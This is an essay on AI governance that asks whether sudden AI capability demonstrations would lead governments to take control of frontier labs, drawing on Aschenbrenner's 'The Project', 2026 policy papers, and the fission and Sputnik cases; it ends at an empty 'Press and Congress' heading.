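# Sudden capability demonstrations as a trigger for state control of AI labs

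## The claim that a capability jump would bring state control

It is an open question in AI governance whether a sudden advance in artificial intelligence would lead a government to take control of the companies behind it. The question has roots in older arguments about nuclear physics and the space race, and it mainly concerns frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. It stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release in April because of its skill at hacking. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on testing such models before release, and the government had another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, taken offline.

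A capability demonstration is an event that shows officials or the public that a technology can do something they did not yet expect. It may be a test, a product release, a published result or a private briefing. A capability jump is an advance clearly larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. A demonstration can astonish officials who have not followed the field even when there has been no jump, and a lab can make a jump months before anyone outside hears of it.

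### Two versions of the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of the claim in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast and secondarily as advice. In his forecast, officials would see AI systems outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving around 2025 or 2026, and technology companies earn more than $100 billion a year from AI. The first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" would follow, perhaps of a model helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the labs might add to the alarm. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington would grow somber, and people in the Pentagon and Congress would begin to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence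 (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

Aschenbrenner expects that project to exist by 2027 or 2028. The labs would merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The argument is that no startup can keep its secrets from determined Chinese intelligence services, that a democracy will not leave a decisive weapon under the sole command of a chief executive, and that the hardest safety decisions will come too fast for ordinary regulation. Aschenbrenner considers literal nationalization possible but thinks something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin is more likely. The labs, cloud companies and government would form a joint venture, which the labs would enter more or less "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's quotation marks).

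*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, speculates that the United States would likely nationalize AI development and seek an arrangement with other leading countries in the event of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at accelerating speed. If the government detects signs of one, the paper recommends that it halt the dangerous system's development, secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and convene experts.

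*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review in June 2026, describes a more gradual escalation. The government first gains visibility into labs through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. Some of this already happens through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under agreements with labs. The next stage is conditional permission, in which officials gain a say over certain releases, who may use a model and whether a lab may publish its weights. The third is operational integration, which involves classified development work, dependence on defence contracts and government priority over scarce chips and electricity. The essay treats outright nationalization as a serious option only if these measures disappoint the government, or after a crisis.

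Four triggers, in the essay's view, could push Washington towards integration or beyond:

- a model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in hacking, biology or autonomous research
- officials lose visibility, because they learn of a major training run or a jump too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves
- the military comes to depend on frontier models and demands assured access
- a geopolitical shock arrives, such as a Chinese breakthrough

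Only the threshold and the Chinese breakthrough are capability demonstrations in the strict sense. Military dependence builds up without surprise, and loss of visibility is a failure to see a jump in time. The essay could therefore be right about growing state control even if demonstrations mattered little. It also partly describes events that had already happened, including the June order and the Fable 5 dispute, so those cannot count as successful predictions.

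The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests, since in both the labs stay at least nominally private. They differ on speed and outcome. Aschenbrenner expects an abrupt mobilization, while the Cairo Review essay predicts a durable arrangement in which private labs operate like regulated strategic infrastructure, because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly. The essay allows one exception, a "truly discontinuous capability shock", which is the case at issue here.

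### Seven links that can fail

Stated in full, the claim is a chain, and each link can break separately.

1. The jump happens. Capability may instead creep up so evenly that no month looks very different from the one before.
2. Officials notice. The labs see the evidence first, and according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* they had, in 2024, only weak obligations to share some of it with governments.
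3. Officials believe it. A company that warns of a dangerous model is also advertising a powerful one, and a sceptical official may hear only the advertisement.
4. They read it as a security threat, and not chiefly as a commercial success or a problem for the labour market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy respond to demonstrations, since deployment and wider social change may follow on quite different timetables. That is advice, however, and officials may prefer to wait for actual harm.
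5. A ready instrument exists. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes "if-then" thresholds, which settle in advance who acts and how once a model shows a given dangerous capability, with no need to predict the date. The same paper finds no existing resource that systematically matches a wide range of AI scenarios to the response capability each would require.
6. Officials use the instrument on the labs. They could aim elsewhere, for example by tightening chip exports to a rival or repairing the government's own networks.
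7. The measure lasts. A court may strike it down, a later president may revoke it, or officials may quietly stop enforcing it.

A long chain of events is less likely than it seems, so someone can find each of the seven steps likely and still be wrong to expect state control. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all seven happening would be about 21% (0.8 to the seventh power). At 90% per step, it would still be slightly less than half. These percentages are invented, and a run of several demonstrations would give the chain several chances to happen.

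### How much control

"State control" covers very different things, and a six-step scale helps to separate them.

| Step | What the state does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | Makes firms disclose what they are doing | A doctor must notify the health authority of a measles case |
| 2. Testing or review before release | Examines a product before customers get it | A regulator reviews a new medicine before pharmacies sell it |
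| 3. Limits on release or access | Decides who may have the product | A pharmacist hands over strong painkillers only on prescription |
| 4. Limits on research or publication | Restricts what people may study or print | A biologist needs official clearance to work with anthrax |
| 5. State direction of the work | Tells a firm what to make, and for whom | A government orders a car maker to build ventilators in a pandemic |
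| 6. State ownership or operation | Owns or runs the enterprise | A government runs the national railway |

Nationalization in the strict sense is the last step. Aschenbrenner's main forecast amounts to state direction. The Cairo Review's visibility stage corresponds to reporting and testing, and its conditional permission corresponds mostly to limits on release. Its path has no separate stage for limits on research and publication, although governments have imposed or sought such limits in nuclear physics and cryptography.

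The scale also avoids confusion over the phrase "soft nationalization", which has been used in two senses. The Cairo Review essay uses it for growing public authority over labs that remain in private hands, and describes this as already under way. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses it for the government taking equity stakes or a share of profits. Either can exist without the other, since a government could hold a tenth of a lab's shares and never influence a release, or own no shares and decide every release. A minority stake is therefore hard to place on the scale, because it is a form of ownership but the control it brings depends on votes and board seats.

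Whether a firm can refuse a government measure matters as much as the measure itself. The June 2026 order rejected licensing and set up a voluntary process for labs to give the government access to certain models before release. But according to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access and continuous consultation even when no rule requires them.

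A government alarmed by a rival's success can also respond with public spending. It can found an agency, pay for science degrees, or build its own laboratory. People often credit the Soviet satellite Sputnik with setting off that kind of effort in the United States in 1957. Such spending expands what the state does without taking decisions away from private firms, and some firms profit from it. It gradually becomes control when a firm comes to depend on the money, or when the government starts to dictate terms as a customer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was of that type, and it did not take a new capability to start it. The company had brought its models into classified work while ruling out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides fought over who sets such limits.

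### When a shock changes policy

Political scientists have studied sudden events and their aftermath for decades, focusing mostly on disasters. In the 1980s John Kingdon, who had interviewed people working on US health and transport policy, described policy-making as three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists refine over years, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Major change becomes possible when the three meet, an opportunity he called a policy window. As Cairney and Zahariadis write in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention shifts before anyone can draft a workable plan. Successful advocates prepare their plan beforehand and wait for a problem to attach it to.

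Thomas Birkland studied one part of this theory, the focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem to the top of the agenda. His book *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes the book's definition of a "potential" focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm to a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. Many such events change nothing, so the word "potential" is important.

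An AI demonstration fits this definition only in part. It can reveal future harm, but if a lab briefs officials in private, it doesn't meet the condition that everyone learns at once. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a later conference paper by Birkland, also reserves the term for events that the main players cannot plan to their own advantage, and companies plan their product launches carefully. A demonstration also has no victims. Birkland contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, with its pictures of oiled birds in the Alaskan wilderness, with the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, which did no visible damage. The nuclear industry could present the accident as proof that its layers of safety equipment worked. A lab that finds a dangerous capability in its own tests and withholds the model can make much the same argument.

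The theory predicts an immediate burst of attention and a short period in which change is possible. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) distinguishes attention from adoption, since an issue can reach the agenda and still fail at the point of decision, where vetoes and party numbers matter. Calls to nationalize AI illustrate this gap. Thierer notes that they surfaced after ChatGPT's debut and again after Mythos, with a period of policy moderation in between. Single events also tend to have weak effects. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which windows for change opened through accumulated experience of a problem, which suggests that a second or third AI scare should matter more than the first.

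The theory is more specific about which proposals win. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, well before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004. Birkland observes that conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. After school shootings, the public debate covered guns, video games, parenting and much else, but Congress mainly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, because it could legislate on those.

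For AI, this suggests that governments would not turn to anything like a Manhattan Project, at least at first. Aschenbrenner concedes that almost no one has worked out how such a project would be organized. More modest tools already existed. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report safety-test results. The Cairo Review essay similarly argues that China has less reason to seize companies because the state already steers them through licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Bolder ideas are slowly starting to be discussed, though. The essay mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

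Cairney and Zahariadis note that US presidents are good at raising issues but often bad at getting major change through Congress, except perhaps in foreign policy. A demonstration that officials see as a national security matter could therefore lead to policy change faster, and with less public argument, than the disaster literature suggests.

### Rival expectations

The simplest alternative is that no shock arrives. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a useful warning must come early enough to act on, make a visceral impression, and be sudden enough for people to experience "a moment". Otherwise people get used to each small change, a process the post calls frog boiling. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that many AI incidents will be near misses that look alarming in a slide presentation, but that few will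 make national headlines. If progress steadily raises the risk of a disaster without causing a series of growing disasters along the way, little will alert people to the danger.

Covid complicates both sides of this argument. Aschenbrenner uses it as the model for a government that responds late but with enormous force. Within a few weeks in early 2020 the country shut down, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. But DeLeo and colleagues conclude that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event, since it came on slowly and did not surprise experts. Fast-rising numbers can apparently prompt the same response as a sudden shock, which weakens the frog-boiling argument, at least where the numbers are deaths. It is doubtful that benchmark scores could have the same effect. DeLeo and colleagues, writing in 2021, also found that the pandemic had not yet produced robust lessons for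 similar hazards, so a huge response does not necessarily leave lasting institutions behind.

Others expect a shock to bring money and partnership. DeLeo and colleagues point out that new laws passed after disasters often do little more than increase funding for existing programmes. Competition can push in the same direction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which each player compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A catastrophe would hurt leader and follower equally, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. A warning that makes everyone think catastrophe would be worse therefore barely changes the incentive to race, as long as second place is worth next to nothing. A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's may even speed up to keep the rival from reaching AGI first.

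The model's conclusion does not apply to warnings severe enough to change the payoffs, for instance by prompting regulators to impose liability on developers. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that labs will restrain themselves after a warning, but a weaker reason to doubt that a government will restrain them. If the players in the race are governments, however, the model predicts that they will increase support for their own labs.

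Officials might also impose narrow rules that later weaken. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how alarm over a newly discovered problem gives way to boredom once people see what the remedies cost. This happens often, but not always. The Exxon Valdez spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed spill prevention and response. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if people do respond well to an AI disaster, it will probably be because they had started worrying beforehand. Kingdon similarly thought that focusing events need to reinforce something "already in the back of people's minds".

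### Reading the cases

Testing the claim against a case requires establishing what the demonstration consisted of and whether there was a real jump behind it. It also requires finding out how officials learned of it, how long that took, which step of the scale they reached, and whether the firms could refuse. How long the response lasted also matters, but Birkland looks at the two years after an event, which is difficult to do for anything that happened in 2026. The hardest part is determining what else could explain the response, such as a war, a rival's progress, lobbying, or a plan that officials already meant to carry out.

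Three Mile Island shows how easily people get that last part wrong. Birkland cites Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's finding that the civilian nuclear option was for practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before the accident that many people believe killed nuclear construction in the United States.

Selection also distorts the record, because people remember the demonstrations that governments acted on and forget the rest. Birkland concedes that researchers using his theory can judge how "focal" an event was only after the fact. If four of twenty striking demonstrations led to state control, but historians recorded those four and only one of the other sixteen, control would appear to follow four times out of five, when the true rate was one in five. Secrecy can bias the record the other way, since a government that acts on a private briefing may leave no public trace for years. For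 public demonstrations, however, the familiar examples almost certainly overstate how often state control follows.

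## Nuclear fission, 1938–1946

The atomic bomb is the most familiar of these examples and the clearest case of a government coming to own an entire technology. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium broke into much lighter elements when they bombarded it with neutrons. Less than eight years later, the US government owned by law all bomb material in the country. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, came in between, but the government did very little for most of the first three years after the discovery.

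### An open discovery

Hahn and Strassmann published their result in January 1939. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split and released a great deal of energy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States that month. Physicists there quickly saw that if each split also released neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei. Such a chain reaction might run a power station or, if uncontrolled, cause a huge explosion.

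Officials heard about the discovery within weeks. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the project, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to brief officials there. The Navy expressed interest and asked the scientists to keep in touch. The public could also read about fission. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, found that the prospect of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although few people thought hard about what it would mean.

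To reach President Roosevelt, the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter dated 2 August 1939. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, though Einstein imagined one so heavy that it would have to travel by boat. The outbreak of war delayed delivery until 11 October, when Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House. According to the National Archives' *Found in the Archives* (2011), Roosevelt learned what the letter contained and told an aide, "This requires action." But *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Department of Energy history, reports that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first, worried about the money, and came round only over breakfast the next morning.

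In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, Roosevelt (1939) told Einstein on 19 October that a committee of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy would investigate. This Uranium Committee met two days later and soon recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 in February 1940, and the first real contract, $40,000 for Columbia, followed in November. Smyth counts sixteen projects approved by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in total. A single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then had a budget of several million dollars.

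### Why so little happened

Part of the delay was reasonable, because splitting a uranium nucleus did not show that a bomb was possible. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is the light form, uranium-235, and experiments in early 1940 showed that slow neutrons split this form. A bomb needs fast neutrons, since a slow reaction would blow the metal apart before releasing much energy. To find out whether uranium-235 could sustain a fast reaction, physicists needed concentrated samples, which nobody had.

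The committee did not push the question very hard either. When it met in April 1940, it knew that a large part of a leading Berlin institute had switched to uranium research, yet it made no definite recommendations and waited for more measurements. In June, Roosevelt placed the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush had hundreds of other claims on scientists' time, such as radar and anti-submarine work, and wanted to know whether uranium could matter in a war he expected the United States to join.

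Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to review fission research. Its panel, under the physicist Arthur Compton, reported in May 1941. As Gosling summarizes the findings, more money might produce radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and a power source for ships in three or four years. The panel could not say when a bomb would be ready, except that it would certainly not be before 1945, and discussed one only in connection with slow neutrons. A second report in July supported the research but promised no immediate applications. Bush found both reports disappointing. The work still received another $267,000 that month, but nobody proposed building a factory.

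### What the British report added

Britain's committee on the same question, code-named MAUD, started work in the spring of 1940. It built on calculations by Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees, of what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235. The committee's report on a uranium bomb, finished in July 1941, gave officials four things that the discovery of fission had not.

A chain reaction in uranium runs away only above a critical mass, which the MAUD Committee put at about ten kilograms, small enough for an aircraft to carry. A bomb with 25 pounds of uranium would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. For comparison, the committee described the munitions ship that blew up in Halifax, Canada, in 1917 and destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. It also outlined a design in which a kind of gun would fire together two pieces of uranium, each too small to explode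 alone.

The MAUD Report also recommended producing bomb material by passing a gaseous uranium compound through very fine mesh many times, because the lighter atoms would get through slightly more easily. A plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, estimated that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

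Several of these judgments were badly wrong. The Americans had no bomb until 1945, and their whole programme cost about $2.2 billion. The committee also dismissed plutonium, an artificial element the Americans later used in the Nagasaki bomb. But Bush now had definite figures from scientists he respected, and other experts could check them. Bush and his colleague James Conant saw a draft in July 1941 and received the official report on 3 October.

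On 9 October Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, a meeting he recalls in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942). Roosevelt agreed to widen the programme, find a special source of money and restrict policy discussions to six people. He allowed Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but Bush needed fresh permission to start production.

### From laboratory to factory

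The Academy's panel, led by Compton, reported again on 6 November, this time on a fast-neutron bomb. It wrote that such weapons might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It estimated that the critical mass was between 2 and 100 kilograms and that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt returned the report with a written "OK" on 19 January 1942.

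In May 1942 Bush's advisers had four ways of making bomb material and could not tell which was best, so they recommended all four. Pursuing them all required construction on a scale no university could manage, so Bush negotiated the project's transfer to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August. In September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project.

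Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium works. Its managers objected that nobody knew whether the chain reaction would work, and they thought mass production by 1945 was unlikely. Groves appealed to their patriotism, and on 1 December he told the company to start design and construction. The next day, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The experiment that best fits the idea of a capability demonstration therefore came after the order to build.

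*Present Status and Future Program* (Bush 1942) proposed that the president ask Congress for at least $315 million early in 1943. By Gosling's account, Roosevelt approved $500 million on 28 December 1942. Thirteen months earlier, the approved projects had totaled $300,000.

### Expert advice or war?

The war shaped every step of this, though it may not explain all of it. Roosevelt created Bush's research committee as France was collapsing, after a meeting of less than ten minutes. He limited Bush to research in October 1941, when the United States was still at peace, and the limit ended once the country was at war. Gosling writes that by spring 1942 the problem had changed from too little money and no deadlines to plenty of money and too little time.

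But the war cannot explain why Bush changed his mind in the summer of 1941. The Academy's July report and the British MAUD draft reached him within days of each other, while the German threat and American neutrality were unchanged. Unlike the Academy's report, the MAUD draft said how a bomb would work and when it might be ready. Smyth notes that the two reviews were independent and that the Academy's panel never received the MAUD draft.

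The British and German cases support the same reading. Britain had done the analysis but could not spare the resources for a full programme while fighting to survive. Fission had been discovered in Germany, which was also at war, but its government never formed a coherent strategy. Most plausibly, the MAUD report convinced American officials that the bomb could work, and the war made them willing to spend almost any amount on it. The report and the war are not fully separate causes, since Britain would hardly have studied the question so urgently in peacetime. Nobody can know whether Roosevelt would have approved the factories if Japan had not attacked.

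American leaders' fear that Germany might be ahead also mattered, and it lasted until an Allied intelligence mission dispelled it in 1944. There had been no German demonstration, but the Americans knew that fission was a German discovery and that a Berlin institute was working on it, and they were afraid for that reason. The Nuclear Museum notes that the German project in fact had little government support and never came close to a bomb.

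### The physicists censor themselves

Scientists tried to limit information about fission before any government did. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and persuaded Britain to keep one of his patents secret. When he proposed secrecy to Fermi in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart uses letters and telegrams to reconstruct what followed.

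Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date they arrived so that nobody lost credit, but would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April 1939 Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay, Bohr was willing to go along and prominent British physicists had offered support. The plan then depended on Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which was measuring how many neutrons each fission released.

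Joliot first replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, and then that he would publish. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose funding for its work on nuclear power. He also thought copies would leak to Germany anyway. A mistaken American press item added to the confusion by suggesting that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the French result.

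The French paper came out on 22 April. It estimated between three and four neutrons per fission, which was somewhat too high, and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart traces official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to this publication. Among others, it alarmed George Thomson, who warned the British government and later chaired the MAUD Committee. Joliot's refusal thus helped to start the German project, but it also contributed to the committee's report, which eventually prompted the US government to act.

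Szilard next asked the Uranium Committee to restrict publication. In April 1940 an admiral attending one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary, and they did. Pegram persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that, without his realizing it, described the easiest route to a bomb.

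The final push for censorship came in June 1940, when nobody stopped two Berkeley physicists from publishing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already argued for censorship at the National Research Council, part of the Academy. He now led a subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers that might be sensitive. The subcommittee's members reviewed these by post and decided which to hold back, promising that the authors would get credit later. Within weeks, they had stopped the publication of almost all sensitive American research on fission.

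Historians disagree about who deserves credit for keeping fission research out of journals. Gosling writes that Bush blocked further articles, while Weart says that physicists ran the system without government participation. Smyth's 1945 account supports Weart's and calls the arrangement "purely voluntary". It worked partly because the field was tiny and a few journals published nearly everything. The fall of France also helped. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Cryptographers faced a similar request in the 1970s, when there was no world war.

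### A monopoly in law

The public learned of the bomb when the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. A year later the US Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which put the technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government already owned the important factories, so the law mostly transferred them from the Army to the commission and prevented anyone from building rivals. Hiroshima led to the law that formalized the monopoly, but it cannot have caused the government takeover, which had begun in 1942.

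The controls on materials were the strictest. The Commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant able to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. A private laboratory that lawfully made plutonium had to give up title to it for compensation. Miners could still dig up ordinary uranium ore, but once it had left the ground, nobody could sell or transfer a significant amount without a licence.

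Congress also banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making bomb material, revoked existing ones with compensation, and required inventors to report new discoveries in these areas within sixty days. Inventors could still patent civilian uses, but the Commission could force owners to license important patents for a reasonable fee.

"Restricted data" covered information about the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material and the use of that material for power. It stayed secret until the Commission decided it was safe to publish, even if a scientist had worked it out independently. Disclosure could bring twenty years in prison, or death if the offender meant to injure the United States and a jury recommended it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation now enforced the kind of secrecy that Breit had arranged by letter.

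Private organizations kept a considerable role. Companies could operate the Commission's plants under contract, as DuPont had done for the Army, if they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. Universities and firms could do research, and the Commission had to support it with money and small quantities of material. But no company could sell atomic power on its own account. *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls the result "a virtual government monopoly".

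The full monopoly lasted eight years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and interest in nuclear electricity was growing. According to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry on the law that replaced the 1946 Act, Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence, use government-owned fuel, hold more patents and see technical information they needed. The government gave up its exclusive title to the fuel in 1964. Secrecy lasted longer, and under the 1954 Act it was still a crime to communicate restricted data.

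| Year | What changed | Position on the scale of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Roosevelt appoints a committee | None |
| 1940 | The government pays for some research; physicists screen papers | No state control; a voluntary version of step 4 |
| 1941 | Federal contracts multiply; officials reorganize the work in December | Step 5 begins |
| 1942 | The Army takes charge and orders factories | Step 5, moving to step 6 |
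| 1943–1945 | Contractors build and run government plants in secret | Step 6, with step 4 |
| 1946 | Congress creates a legal monopoly | Step 6, with steps 1, 3 and 4 in law |
| 1954 | Companies may own licensed reactors | Mainly steps 1 to 3 for civilian power; step 4 remains |

The government directed and owned the work before it had any general rules on reporting or licensing, because in 1942 companies had no product to report or release. The Cairo Review essay predicts roughly the opposite order for AI, with reporting first and closer integration later.

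### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

Aschenbrenner borrows the project's name for his forecast, and parts of the comparison are accurate. The government had barely supported the technology, then began spending heavily on it within about a year. DuPont's role also resembles the defence-contractor relationship that he considers more likely than nationalization. But he expects frightening demonstrations to cause the mobilization, whereas Gosling concludes that "no single decision" created the bomb project. Officials committed themselves in stages, based mostly on calculations.

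The larger difficulty is that there was no fission industry to take over. In 1939 and 1940, most of the American work took place in university laboratories, mainly with money from private foundations. There were no shareholders to compensate and no service that millions of people used. Frontier labs already own valuable models and sell access to them, so a government that wanted to own the technology would have to buy or seize those businesses. The 1946 Act promised fair payment for whatever the government took, but there was little to take because the government had already paid for nearly everything that mattered.

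The state was also the only buyer for uranium-235 in 1942, so no company would have built a plant to separate it without a government order. Groves could therefore set the goal, the schedule and the level of secrecy without considering commercial demand. When companies began to see a commercial future in nuclear power, Congress moved from ownership towards licensing. Because the commercial market came first for AI, the licensing system of 1954 may be a better guide than the Army's project of 1942.

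## Sputnik, 1957–1958

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a polished metal ball of 184 pounds that circled the Earth about every 96 minutes and sent out a beep that radio amateurs could pick up. Everyone learned of it at once, whereas the case for the atomic bomb had reached officials through letters and secret reports. Within a year the United States had a new military research agency, a civilian space agency and a large federal programme for science education. Commentators have since called several AI systems a "Sputnik moment", from the Go-playing program AlphaGo to the Chinese model DeepSeek, often because they expect or want a response on that scale.

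### From the first launch to NASA

The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The American project, Vanguard, was run by the Navy and depended on a new rocket. While its engineers were still testing, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik II on 3 November, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. On 6 December, in front of invited press, Vanguard rose about three feet and exploded. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958, using a rocket it had already flown.

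The United States created two new agencies within a year of Sputnik's launch. On 7 February 1958 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run military research on satellites and missile defence. President Eisenhower signed the law establishing the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 29 July and the National Defense Education Act on 2 September. NASA opened on 1 October.

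Whether Sputnik reflected a jump in capability depends on the capability in question. The United States could have orbited a satellite first. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a study of the president's decisions, an Army rocket climbed 682 miles in September 1956, and its designer, Wernher von Braun, had orders not to hide a satellite in the nose cone. Four days after Sputnik, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Army could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier.

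The weight was more of a surprise. Vanguard's first test satellite weighed about three and a half pounds, and Quarles conceded to the National Security Council that Soviet rockets were more powerful than the United States had believed. That summer the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. Some Americans had doubted the claim, but the launch made it credible. The rocket's size was partly a sign of weakness, since Soviet engineers could not yet build light instruments or alloys and needed the extra thrust. Their guidance systems were also behind American ones, and their warheads did not yet fit the missile. Many people nevertheless took Sputnik as proof that the Soviet Union had a usable missile force.

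### What officials knew

The US government had expected a Soviet satellite for years. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings through declassified files. In December 1955, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they estimated that it could do so by the end of that year. Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), briefed Eisenhower on the subject several times, though nobody could give an exact launch date.

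Ryan and Keeley published this account in the CIA's journal, and the agency had long been accused of missing Sputnik. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton, quoted in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), was somewhat sceptical, saying that officials sometimes write such documents to protect themselves from blame. However, the dated estimates are hard to dismiss. Officials had also predicted the public reaction. A National Security Council policy of May 1955 noted that the first country to launch would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits", and Nelson Rockefeller, then an aide to Eisenhower, called it a race the country must not lose.

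Eisenhower chose not to race because he wanted a scientific satellite that would neither slow the military missile programmes nor expose their technology. He also had a legal motive. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, which violated Soviet airspace. Eisenhower admitted that he would consider similar flights over the United States an act of war. Satellites could do the same work without that risk if other countries accepted their right to pass overhead. Sputnik crossed many borders, and no government protested. The record of a White House meeting on 8 October includes the remark that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing that space was free to all.

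Eisenhower also knew from the U-2 photographs that the Soviet Union had not begun to deploy long-range missiles. Dulles suggested revealing the flights to calm the public, but Eisenhower refused to endanger them. He therefore had to ask the public to trust him while withholding his best evidence. At a press conference on 9 October he said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few reporters were convinced.

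### Press and Congress

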